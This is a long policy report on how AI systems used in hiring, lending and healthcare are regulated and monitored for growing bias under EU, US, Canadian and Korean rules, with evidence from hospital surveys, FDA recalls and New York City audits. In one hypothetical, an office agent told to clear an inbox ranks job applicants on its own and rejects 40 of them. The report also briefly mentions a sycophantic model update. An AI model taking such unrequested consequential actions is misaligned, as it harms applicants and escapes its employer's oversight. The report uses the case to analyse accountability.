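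Guidelines from the European Commission could settle how much detail is enough. In May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines that cover only which systems count as high-risk, as Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) explain in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*. The guidelines on substantial modification were still forthcoming in June. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the EU has postponed the high-risk rules for hiring systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, which gives providers some time to prepare.

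### Four changes to a hiring system

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) tests the definition of substantial modification on realistic cases. The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank, published the paper in a series that received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. CERRE says these members bear no responsibility for the paper's contents. Such companies would benefit from a narrow definition, and Schnurr recommends keeping routine updates outside it. But the paper also suggests a periodic review that would give companies more work, and its cases show real gaps in the law.

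In the main case, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its staff then use the system to choose employees for promotion, feed it attendance records and performance reviews, and add a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Schnurr thinks these changes probably amount to a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate them. Four smaller changes are harder to classify.

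The retailer might extend the system to all its job vacancies without adding data or features. Schnurr finds it ambiguous whether this is a new purpose, because both uses fall under recruitment, a single entry on the Act's list of high-risk uses. It should count as a new purpose if the provider assessed the system only for entry-level jobs, because fair ranking of shop assistants is weak evidence that the system ranks accountants fairly.

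The retailer might also retrain the model regularly on the last 12 months of applications. This is routine, but it may make the model more accurate for some groups and less accurate for others. A provider that planned for retraining could avoid a new assessment, so the limits in its plan are important. In the earlier example of 10,000 people, the update would have met a limit on overall accuracy but breached a limit set for each group.

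In another variant, the retailer uses the supplier's settings page to change how much each criterion counts and to lower the score needed for the shortlist. These changes can have a large effect on applicants even though the code and training data stay the same. Suppose 30% of group A and 20% of group B reach the original cut-off, while 60% and 35% reach the lower one. The gap between the groups grows from 10 percentage points to 25. The supplier could prevent unexpected effects like this by testing a range of settings before sale and blocking any others.

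Finally, the supplier might replace the general-purpose model inside the product with a newer version that significantly changes the system's accuracy. If that version did not exist at the first assessment, the provider could at most have specified the tests that any replacement must pass. A plan that merely mentions "newer models" should not be enough, because newer versions are not reliably fairer.

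These cases all depend on what the first assessment covered, but sometimes there was no first assessment. For example, personnel staff might gradually start using the company's general-purpose assistant to compare candidates. No provider would have assessed the assistant for hiring or set limits on how it may change, so there would be no baseline for judging an update. Schnurr asks the Commission to address such gradual shifts, as well as agents that take on high-risk tasks without anyone deciding that they should.

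### A hospital where four systems interact

Another of Schnurr's cases concerns a hospital that uses four systems from different suppliers. Each has passed its own assessment.

| System | What it does | What it takes from the others |
|---|---|---|
| A | Estimates a patient's risk before surgery | Nothing |
| B | Suggests doses of anaesthetic during surgery | A's risk score |
| C | Warns staff if a patient gets worse after surgery | A's risk class, which sets how easily an alert goes off |
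| D | Helps to allocate beds and plan discharges | C's estimate of the risk of getting worse |

A's supplier recalibrates its model on more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for older people. The supplier had declared this change in advance, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But the scores B and C now receive mean something different from the scores they were tested with, and C may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

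Suppose C catches 90% of the high-risk patients who get worse, but only 70% of the low-risk ones, because it uses a less sensitive setting for them to avoid false alarms. Before the update, A overestimated older people's risk and put 80% of the older patients who would later get worse in the high-risk class. C therefore caught

0.80 × 90% + 0.20 × 70% = 86%.

The update corrects the overestimate, and A now puts only 50% of them in that class:

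0.50 × 90% + 0.50 × 70% = 80%.

For every 100 older patients who get worse, C misses 20 instead of 14, even though A's estimates have improved on average. B may also suggest different doses, and any change in C's estimates could affect D's advice on who can go home. A's supplier could show that its update made the system fairer to older people, even if the hospital's care for them became less safe.

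### How broad a plan should be

A broad plan spares makers repeated reviews and lets them repair a bias quickly. If every correction required a new assessment, some makers would leave a known fault in place. Schnurr warns that too wide a definition of substantial modification could discourage improvements in this way. It could also discourage testing, because regulators might treat a provider's trial of a new version on some of its users as the release of a modified system. The Act lets providers test high-risk systems in real conditions, but it requires registration, oversight and participants' informed consent.

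A broad plan can permit changes that nobody has examined. Schnurr notes that providers can choose how much their first assessment covers, and that this determines who has to reassess the system later. A hiring company could declare that it may retrain its model on any applications, change any weights and replace the model at any time. It could then claim that almost everything it did was planned.

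A plan for changing an AI system can be approved before anyone has seen the future model if it sets strict tests for the changes. It can safely allow many technical changes if it sets limits for each group, requires fresh test cases and compares every version with the original. But tests catch only the harms that someone thought to measure, as OpenAI found with its sycophantic GPT-4o update. A change should therefore require a new assessment if it adds a new ability, such as judging people from videos, or brings in a new group of people, even if the maker predicted it.

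The EU's general guide to product rules, which Schnurr cites, says that in a new assessment, a maker doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that a modification leaves unaffected. This weakens the case for very broad plans, since narrower ones would burden makers less than they might fear.

Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification, but acknowledges the extra burden. Comparing each version with the original, as the FDA recommends, does part of this with less work. But if the maker keeps using old test cases and the population has since changed, the comparison can miss harm. Plans should therefore expire after a few years unless the maker renews them with recent data. Regulators can't rely on incident reports to reveal that a plan was too broad. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's adverse event database can't capture a gradual decline,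 because such a decline isn't a reportable event.

None of this solves the problem of systems that affect one another. The FDA asks makers to consider how a change affects the device's other functions, and whether they need to test the device with connected equipment. That works when the maker knows what the equipment is, but in Schnurr's hospital, A's supplier may not know that C exists. Regulators could assess the four systems as one, but an update to any of them might require a new assessment of them all, which would bring back the delays that advance approval is meant to avoid.

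The hospital is better placed to find the problem because it knows how its systems connect. Before accepting A's update, it could run the old and new versions on the same recent patients, pass both sets of scores through B, C and D, and compare the final advice for each age group. It would need notice from A's supplier and temporary access to both versions. C's supplier should also state which risk scores it used in its own tests, so the hospital can tell when A's new scores no longer resemble them.

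## Who the law holds responsible

In a hospital with four connected systems, the staff can see the effects of an update, but only the supplier knows what it changed. If a system is high-risk, the EU's AI Act divides responsibility between the supplier, which it calls the provider, and the hospital, which it calls the deployer. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples of high-risk systems, including software that sorts CVs, scores exams or denies people loans. The United States has no general law of this kind, and its federal government and states disagree about what counts as bias.

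### The provider's duties in the EU

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act (AI Act Service Desk) covers high-risk systems that continue to learn in use. Their providers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and address any feedback loops that remain. It is less clear whether this rule covers a lending model that stays fixed for a year until someone retrains it on the loans it approved. That model can entrench its errors in the same way, but its provider could argue that it doesn't "continue to learn".

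The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to carry out post-market monitoring. For as long as a system is in use, its provider must follow a written plan to actively collect and analyse data on its performance and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The article doesn't specify which groups to compare, how often, or how large a gap in performance is too large. But providers do have a baseline, because their technical documentation must state how accurate the system is for the specific groups it is meant to serve (Schnurr, 2026, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*).

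Where relevant, monitoring must also cover interactions with other AI systems. Deman argues that the Act leaves a gap on emergent bias. The requirement to monitor interactions covers one possible source of such bias, but each provider can study only the interactions it knows about.

Providers must also report serious incidents to national authorities. According to the law firm Freshfields, these incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example of such a breach.

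artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* sets out the deadlines. The provider must report as soon as it finds a likely causal link, and at most 15 days after it learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of EU law. A first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate and correct the fault. It must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could hide the cause, so a provider that rolls back a model should keep the faulty version.

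These deadlines suit a sudden failure better than a gap that grows over two years. The 15 days begin when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, so they may never begin if nobody compares results between groups. A provider that finds a gap must still judge whether it breaks discrimination law, which it can't do from the percentages alone. For medical devices, which have their own reporting rules, the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. The maker of the hospital's system would therefore have to decide whether missing more of group B's cases was unlawful discrimination before it knew whether this article applied.

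### The deployer's duties in the EU

Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. It must also use those instructions to monitor the system and, where relevant, tell the provider what it finds. If the deployer has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

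Much therefore depends on the provider's instructions. A provider could ask hospitals to report every three months how many patients they have with each form of the disease. These totals would supply the half of the calculation that the maker of the hospital's system lacked. If the provider asks only for reports of technical faults, the hospital can follow the instructions and still miss the 9-point gap.

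Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for many of the checks that monitoring requires. If a court used a tool to predict reoffending within two years and kept the logs for only six months, it would delete the early scores long before it could tell which were wrong. Deployers should keep the logs they need until the outcomes are known, as far as data protection law allows.

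Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following financial rules on internal governance. Those rules exist mainly to keep banks financially sound, so they may not lead a bank to compare groups of applicants.

Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, and employers must tell staff before using one at work. This should make complaints more likely.

### When a deployer becomes the provider

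The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* describes three ways in which a deployer takes on the provider's duties:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract may divide the duties differently.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

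If an employer buys a general-purpose assistant for writing letters and then uses it to rank job applicants, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must assess, document and monitor that system. The company that sold the assistant is no longer the provider of that system, but it must cooperate with the employer. The European Union's 2026 amending regulation specifies that this includes, where relevant, giving the employer technical documents, a list of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. It also made failure to cooperate punishable by the Act's middle tier of fines, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for large companies.

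The seller owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. One sentence in its terms of use may be enough. The Act is right to hold the employer responsible, because it chose the new use and the seller can't test for every possible purpose. But an employer will struggle to carry out the provider's duties without access to the model, so it should treat such a sentence in the terms of use as a reason to buy a different product for hiring.

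### Why the EU postponed the rules

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, changed when the main duties for high-risk AI systems begin. The law firm Cooley gives the old and new dates.

| Type of high-risk system | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Separate systems for uses such as hiring, credit and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

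The regulation postpones only some of the Act's articles, including Articles 15, 25 and 26. The articles on monitoring and incident reports are in a different chapter, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* concludes that they have applied to AI in many regulated products since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system are also postponed, so it is hard to see which systems the monitoring and reporting duties could cover before the new dates.

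The regulation also removed the Commission's duty to adopt a binding template for providers' monitoring plans by February 2026. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The AI Act Service Desk says that dropping this harmonised plan gives businesses more flexibility. A hospital system and a hiring tool need different plans, but without a common minimum, a provider could write a plan that tracks only overall accuracy, and authorities would find it harder to compare providers.

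The EU's main argument for the delay is that neither the technical standards that would show providers how to comply nor the national authorities meant to supervise them were ready in time. If the duties had started on schedule, companies would have had to guess what regulators would accept, and might have had to repeat expensive work once the standards appeared. Large companies can afford to guess wrong more easily than small ones. Some companies might have withdrawn useful products.

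The case against the delay is that people will go without these protections in hiring, credit and education for another 16 months, although companies have known about the duties since 2024. Companies don't need a finished standard to count errors by group or to report a discriminatory system. The new timetable is also tight, because the guidance on monitoring plans may arrive only three months before the first duties begin.

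The delay also allows more systems to qualify for a lasting exemption. If a system was on the market before the relevant date, the Act covers it only if its design later changes significantly, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption also applies to new copies of the same model. A company could therefore start selling a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it for years without following the high-risk rules, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

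The delay is easier to defend for the formal assessments, which depend most on the missing standards, than for monitoring and incident reports. The exemption is the weakest part. It makes sense only if a system becomes no more dangerous while its design stays the same, but the hospital's model developed its 9-point gap without any change. It also gives companies a reason to put off improvements, including corrections of bias, that might bring an old system under the Act. The EU should at least require monitoring of exempt systems.

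### What US federal agencies must do

The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It covers federal agencies' own use of "high-impact" AI, systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact, train its operators, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal.

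Agencies must also monitor an AI system once it is running, both for changes in the system, its data or the setting in which they use it, and for harm that may violate privacy or civil rights law. Agencies had a year to comply. After that, they must stop any use that does not comply unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver.

The memorandum replaced M-24-10, from 2024, which required agencies to test for significant disparities between demographic groups, reduce any that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, and keep checking for discrimination once a system was in use. The 2025 version refers to civil rights law but does not separately require agencies to look for disparities. Agencies can still compare groups as part of their monitoring, but they have more freedom to decide that this is unnecessary.

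### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Under US law, disparate impact means that a practice disadvantages a protected group even though nobody intended it to. The Supreme Court accepted the idea in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a case about an employer that required high school diplomas and test scores for jobs that did not need them. Congress wrote the idea into employment law in 1991. An employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business.

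In April 2025, President Trump signed executive order 14281, which told agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules as far as the law allows. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints of discrimination at work, moved to close cases that were based only on disparate impact. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

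An executive order can't repeal an act of Congress, so job applicants can still sue. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an applicant claims that Workday's screening software discriminated against him and others. A federal court ruled in 2024 that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software. In 2025 the court let applicants aged 40 or over pursue an age discrimination claim together. These rulings mean that a supplier can't assume only its customers will face such claims, though they didn't decide whether the software was biased.

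### What counts as bias

People on both sides of this dispute say they oppose discrimination. They disagree about when unequal results amount to it.

Opponents of disparate-impact liability argue that discrimination means treating someone differently because of a trait such as race. They say a fair test will produce unequal rates if groups differ in qualifications or experience. If unequal rates alone can lead to a lawsuit, employers may quietly balance the numbers by treating individuals according to race, which the law was meant to prevent.

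Supporters argue that intent is hard to prove and that a careless rule can hurt people as much as one meant to hurt them. In their view, a test that has little to do with the job and screens out one group wrongs that group's members whatever the employer intended. They add that the law doesn't demand equal results, because an employer may keep a test it can justify. They say intent is an especially poor guide with software, since a model can pick up a pattern no one chose.

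The same disagreement extends to chatbots. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the order, developers introduce bias when they change a model's answers for the sake of diversity. Critics reply that training data already contain past prejudice, so an uncorrected model isn't neutral either.

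A monitoring team can produce evidence that matters to both supporters and opponents of disparate-impact law. If a system scores the same CV lower under a name typical of one group, both sides have reason to object. If it selects 30% of one group and 20% of another, supporters will ask the employer to justify its criteria, while opponents will first want evidence of different treatment. The sides also disagree about some remedies, such as lowering one group's cut-off, which some see as correcting an unfair result and others see as discrimination itself.

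### State laws in the US

Illinois and Texas have AI laws that differ on whether discrimination must be intentional. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on protected groups, even if the employer did not intend it. A Texas law that took effect the same day prohibits developing or using AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact alone is not enough to show that intent. A Texas employer that selects 30% of one group and 20% of another could still face a federal lawsuit, but that gap alone would not prove a breach of the state's AI law.

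California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to automated hiring systems. They require employers to keep related records for four years, compared with the EU's six-month minimum for logs. Courts may consider whether an employer tested its system for bias and how it responded to the results. New York City requires yearly bias audits of some hiring tools.

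Colorado's AI Act of 2024 came closest to the EU's approach. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, review each high-risk system every year and report any discrimination they found to the state's attorney general. The legislature postponed the act's start from February to June 2026, then replaced the act that May.

The new law, which starts on 1 January 2027, drops the duty of care and the yearly reviews. Companies must instead tell people when an automated system plays a material part in a decision about, for example, a job or a loan. Someone who gets an unfavourable decision can ask for an explanation, correct wrong data and request a human review. These rights will help people whose records contain mistakes, but they are a poor substitute for the yearly reviews because an applicant who sees only their own decision cannot detect a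 disparity across many decisions.

Businesses had objected that Colorado's original act was vague and costly. In a December 2025 executive order, the president also criticised the law by name, arguing that it might push models to give false answers to avoid unequal effects. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It doesn't cancel those laws by itself, so companies operating nationwide still have to follow several sets of rules.

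### Canada and South Korea

Canada's federal government has required its departments to monitor automated decisions since 2020, under the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Before launch, a department must complete and publish an impact assessment, which places the system on one of four impact levels, and must test its data for unintended bias. After launch, it must check the system's results for unintended outcomes and review the assessment, both on a regular schedule. It must also review the assessment whenever it changes what the system does or whom it covers, a rule that deals directly with redeployment. But the directive doesn't apply to private companies or provincial governments, and it relies on the government to discipline its own departments.

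South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies that offer "high-impact" AI, for example in health care, hiring or lending, to run a risk management plan, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records of these measures. The act explicitly requires a system for monitoring safety incidents only for models trained with an extremely large amount of computing power. Most hiring and lending tools fall far below that level, so any check for growing disparities in them depends on what their risk management plans contain. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is less than a large company would save by skipping the monitoring, and the government promised at least a year without fines.

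### What voluntary standards ask for

Organisations can also follow published standards, whether or not a law applies to them. Three of these cover monitoring in different ways.

The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), groups risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Its recommendations include evaluating fairness and bias and recording the results, monitoring how a system behaves in use, and planning for appeals, incidents, changes and retirement. It is free and any organisation can adapt it, but NIST doesn't certify organisations that use it. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended removing the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion.

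ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) describes how to run a management system for AI. An organisation sets objectives, assigns responsibilities, assesses how its systems affect people, monitors them and corrects the problems it finds. It also has to settle who is responsible for what among its suppliers and customers. Outside auditors can certify that it does all this. Certification shows that the organisation has a process for finding problems, but not that its systems treat groups equally. Certification also doesn't create a legal presumption that the organisation complies with the EU's AI Act, because the EU reserves that effect for its own harmonised standards.

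IEEE 7003 (2024), from a professional body for engineers, is the only one of the three that deals specifically with bias. Its users keep a "bias profile", a record of the decisions they make about bias throughout a system's life. They identify who could be affected, check whether the data represent those people, and watch for drift in the data or in what the data mean. When staff leave or the supplier changes, whoever takes over can use the profile to see which groups the previous team compared and why.

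None of these standards sets a maximum gap between groups. That is reasonable for documents that cover every kind of system, but an organisation can follow all three and still tolerate a large disparity. The standards are most useful to a buyer that writes specific duties into a contract. For example, a hospital could require its supplier to keep a bias profile and share the updated version before each release.

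### What the deployer knows and the provider needs

The EU divides the work between providers and deployers, but neither has to share all the information this division depends on. Providers need data on outcomes to monitor accuracy, and deployers usually hold it, as when a hospital knows which patients turned out to be ill or an employer knows which recruits did well. Under Article 72, deployers "may" provide such data. Article 26 requires them to inform the provider where relevant, but it doesn't oblige a hospital to send its results every quarter.

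Privacy law limits what deployers can send to the provider. Under Article 4a, a deployer that uses ethnic data to look for bias can't pass that data on. It can calculate the rates for each group itself and send only those, provided the groups are large enough that no one can be identified. The contract should specify which rates the deployer will calculate and when. Otherwise, each hospital may use different groups and definitions, and the provider won't be able to combine the results.

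Providers can also lack information about the models their products use. Schnurr points out that a provider must keep logs only if it controls them. When its product sends requests to another company's model over the internet, that company usually holds the logs of what the model did. The provider of a hiring tool may then see that the tool began rejecting more older applicants in March, but not whether the model behind it changed that month.

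### Systems built from several suppliers' parts

A hiring product might use a language model from one company, a cloud service from another, and fine-tuning data from a third. Article 25(4) requires the product's provider to have a written agreement with each supplier that specifies the information and access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

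The provider can't sign an agreement with a supplier it doesn't know about. Schnurr therefore proposes passing information along the existing chain of contracts, in a paper from the same industry-supported CERRE series as the one on substantial modification. The provider would ask its direct suppliers, who would ask theirs. Only suppliers with a direct contract for the high-risk system would have duties under the article, and they could rule out high-risk uses in advance. A supplier that knew of such a use and accepted it, for instance by marketing its product for hiring, could not use a disclaimer to avoid these duties.

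A chain is more practical than dozens of separate contracts, and it adapts when a supplier changes. But it would suit large model developers. If a cloud company stands between the developer and the hiring firm, the developer would have no duty to the hiring firm under Article 25(4), even though its model may shape the product more than any other part. Schnurr concedes that the article largely leaves open what suppliers further up the chain owe one another. The Commission could close this gap by requiring each supplier to obtain the same commitments from its own suppliers.

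A provider can ask its supplier about a fault it has noticed, but it can't ask about an update it has never heard of. Schnurr recommends that contracts cover both suppliers' answers to questions and unprompted notice of changes and new risks. A regulator or trusted outsider, rather than the customer, could check very sensitive details.

Contracts matter even more after an incident, because Article 73 does not require suppliers to help the provider investigate. One faulty model may also cause incidents in many products at once. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Office now has sole charge of systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company developed both, and receives incident reports about them. National authorities supervise most others. Two hiring tools that run on the same model may therefore have different supervisors. National authorities must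 pass every serious incident on to the Commission, which could link incidents caused by the same model, but only if the reports name the model and its version.

### Agents that take on high-risk tasks

Agents make these problems harder because they choose some of their own tools. An agent that assesses job applicants might search the web for each one and rely on whatever it finds. Schnurr notes that the connection to a web service may exist only while the agent is running. The provider can't agree on terms with every site in advance, and a site's owner may never learn that the site's pages influenced a hiring decision.

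An agent can also enter a high-risk use that nobody chose. Suppose a manager asks a general office agent to clear a full inbox. The agent finds 60 job applications there, ranks them and sends rejections to the bottom 40. Under Article 25, the employer becomes a provider if it changes the system's intended purpose, but it could say that it changed nothing. The agent's developer could point to terms of use that forbid hiring decisions. Unless one of them is responsible as the provider, nobody has to monitor how the agent treats applicants. CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) confirms that it is particularly unclear when a change of purpose creates new duties for general-purpose and agentic systems.

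The employer should be responsible for what the agent does with its access, because the employer decided to let it read the inbox and send messages, and could have required approval before any message to an applicant. The developer should share the responsibility, because it can foresee that office agents will come across job applications and can make the agent stop and ask when they do. A disclaimer in the terms of use does not make the agent stop. The guidelines that the Commission is preparing on responsibilities along the AI value chain should state that letting an agent perform a high-risk task counts as a change of purpose, even if nobody asked the agent to perform it.

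## Whether organisations monitor in practice

The EU's main duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027, so nobody can yet check how well companies carry them out. Most evidence on what organisations do in practice comes from the United States and is mainly about hospitals, medical device makers and employers in New York City.

### What practitioners report

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, held three workshops on monitoring in April and May 2025. According to Rao and colleagues, 33 people from federal agencies attended one, 26 outside experts another, and 157 people the third, which was for a NIST consortium. The organisers also reviewed 87 papers. They sorted what they had heard and read into six kinds of monitoring:

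- Functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- Operations: does the service run reliably?
- Human factors: how do people use the system, and can they understand it?
- Security: can someone attack or misuse it?
- Compliance: does it follow laws and other rules?
- Large-scale impacts: what does it do to people and society?

None of the six categories is specifically about unequal treatment. One attendee asked how to tell whether some groups suffer more adverse events than others, and the organisers put this question under large-scale impacts. A team could therefore monitor something in every category without comparing groups.

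Attendees said they lacked trusted methods and often didn't know what to measure, or what to do when they found an anomaly. Suppliers and users also don't share information, partly because activity logs may contain personal data and suppliers have promised business customers privacy. New releases arrive faster than staff can check them. Companies have weak incentives, since customers may not pay extra for monitoring and companies gain little by reporting incidents. Monitoring also requires computing power, human reviewers and experts who are hard to hire.

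The attendees' accounts are good evidence that the problems exist, because people in very different jobs described them. They can't show how common each problem is or which one matters most. The organisers chose people for the smaller workshops because they knew about monitoring, so organisations that do none were probably underrepresented. Nobody checked the accounts, and the organisers worked from notes, without recordings. The organisers also focused on generative AI, so some of the findings may not apply to a hospital's predictive model.

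### What hospitals report

The American Hospital Association asks every US hospital about its information technology. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses the answers from 2024, when 51% of the hospitals studied responded. It reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI with their electronic records, up from 66% a year earlier. The table covers the 1,587 hospitals that used predictive AI.

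| Share of predictive models | Tested for accuracy | Tested for bias | Evaluated or monitored after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or most | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Some or few | 11% | 17% | 20% |
| Respondent didn't know | 15% | 21% | 18% |

So 74% of these hospitals tested at least some models for bias, and only about 5% said they tested none.

An earlier analysis, of the 2023 survey, found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models tested them for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to the University of Minnesota. The 44% almost certainly counts only hospitals that tested all or most of their models for bias, since Chang and colleagues report 44% for that group in 2023 and 73% for hospitals that tested at least some. Comparing it with the 74% for the following year would therefore overstate the improvement. The share of hospitals that tested all or most of their models rose from 44% to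 57%, which is still a clear improvement.

The figures probably make practice look better than it is. Hospitals reported on their own practices, and a hospital that had compared two groups once, years ago, could say that it tests for bias. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that the survey covered tests on data from the hospital or its health system. More than three quarters of the hospitals belonged to a system with several hospitals, so some may have counted tests on another hospital's patients. The survey also didn't cover the results of the tests or whether anyone acted on them.

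The "don't know" answers are hard to interpret because the respondent was typically the chief information officer, who may not follow the work of a clinical committee. Even so, if that officer doesn't know whether anyone tests for bias, the hospital may be slow to correct a gap.

Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to test their models. They were also less likely to use predictive AI at all. Among independent hospitals, 37% had it, compared with 86% of hospitals in a larger system.

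### Adverse events and recalls

Makers of medical devices must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) studied 823 AI devices and found 943 such reports from 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports. Among devices without AI, the equivalent share was about 85%.

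One blood glucose meter had 275 reports, many of which described mistakes by users, such as using expired test strips. Its maker may report more diligently than others, so the count doesn't show that the meter is unsafe. The database also doesn't record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. Every report lacked the location of the event and about a third lacked the date, which makes it hard to tell whether a device started to fail at one hospital or after one update.

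Even complete reports would miss a slow or unequal loss of performance. The FDA designed its reporting system for devices such as stents and hip implants, where a fault usually shows up in an individual patient. Babic and colleagues give the example of a model that tells each of 100 patients they have an 80% chance of a disease that only 30 of them have. The model is badly wrong, but no single case proves it, because one in five people with an 80% risk should turn out healthy. Individual cases wouldn't reveal the hospital's 9-point gap either, because nothing distinguishes the extra patients the AI system misses from the others it misses.

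Babic and colleagues suggest that makers send the FDA an update every three months on changes to a device's training data, the conditions in which hospitals use it, and its performance. These updates would be much better suited to detecting gradual decline than reports of single events. They would also need to include error rates for each group to show whether performance is declining more for some groups than others.

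Recalls are another source of evidence. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records. Makers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), for a total of 182 recalls, 109 of which involved diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of all the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. When the study ended, 108 recalls were still unresolved, including 20 that had been open for more than three years.

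Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) found a weaker link among 903 devices, 43 of which their makers had recalled. Devices with no information on clinical studies had a recall rate about 1.4 times as high as those with published studies, but the plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference. Updates are another likely cause of recalls, since *Regulatory insights from 27 years of artificial intelligence* found that software changes contribute substantially to them.

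A low recall rate is reassuring only if makers look for faults and report them. Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that makers didn't label as recalls, so their figures would not include a biased model that a company quietly corrected. Their categories also don't separate errors that affect everyone from those that mainly affect one group. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that many of the FDA's public summaries lacked patients' demographic characteristics and any assessment of bias, so outsiders may not know how a device performed across groups at the start.

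### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, provides a test of whether employers measure bias when the law requires it. An employer may use an automated tool to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion only if an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool.

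The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by the highest one. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is

40% / 50% = 0.8.

US agencies have long used a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio below 0.8 and keep using the tool.

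Few employers have published audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 in the law's first six months. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching for audits published up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits of particular tools and jobs. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted an audit, although an industry report found that more than 98% use software to track applicants.

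A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. Applicant-tracking software may only store CVs. Even a tool that scores people falls under the law only if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet these conditions, and an outsider can't see how a recruiter weighs a score. Searchers may also have missed a published audit. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier researchers who called this situation "null compliance", because the lack of an audit doesn't show whether the employer complied.

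In 83% of the existing audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, which can change the result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so women's selection rate is 0.9 times men's. If 20 more applicants of unknown sex were all women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 45 out of 120, or 37.5%, and the ratio would fall to 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for audits that gave the number of unknown applicants, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case for each group. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the others.

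Yearly audits should also show whether a tool is getting worse, but these rarely can. Some employers replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address. Without a version number, readers can't tell whether a changed ratio reflects a new model or new applicants. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a company can rely on an audit that includes none of its own applicants. If there is too little real data, auditors may use test data instead, and one audit used scores from a random number generator, which can't show how the tool treats real people.

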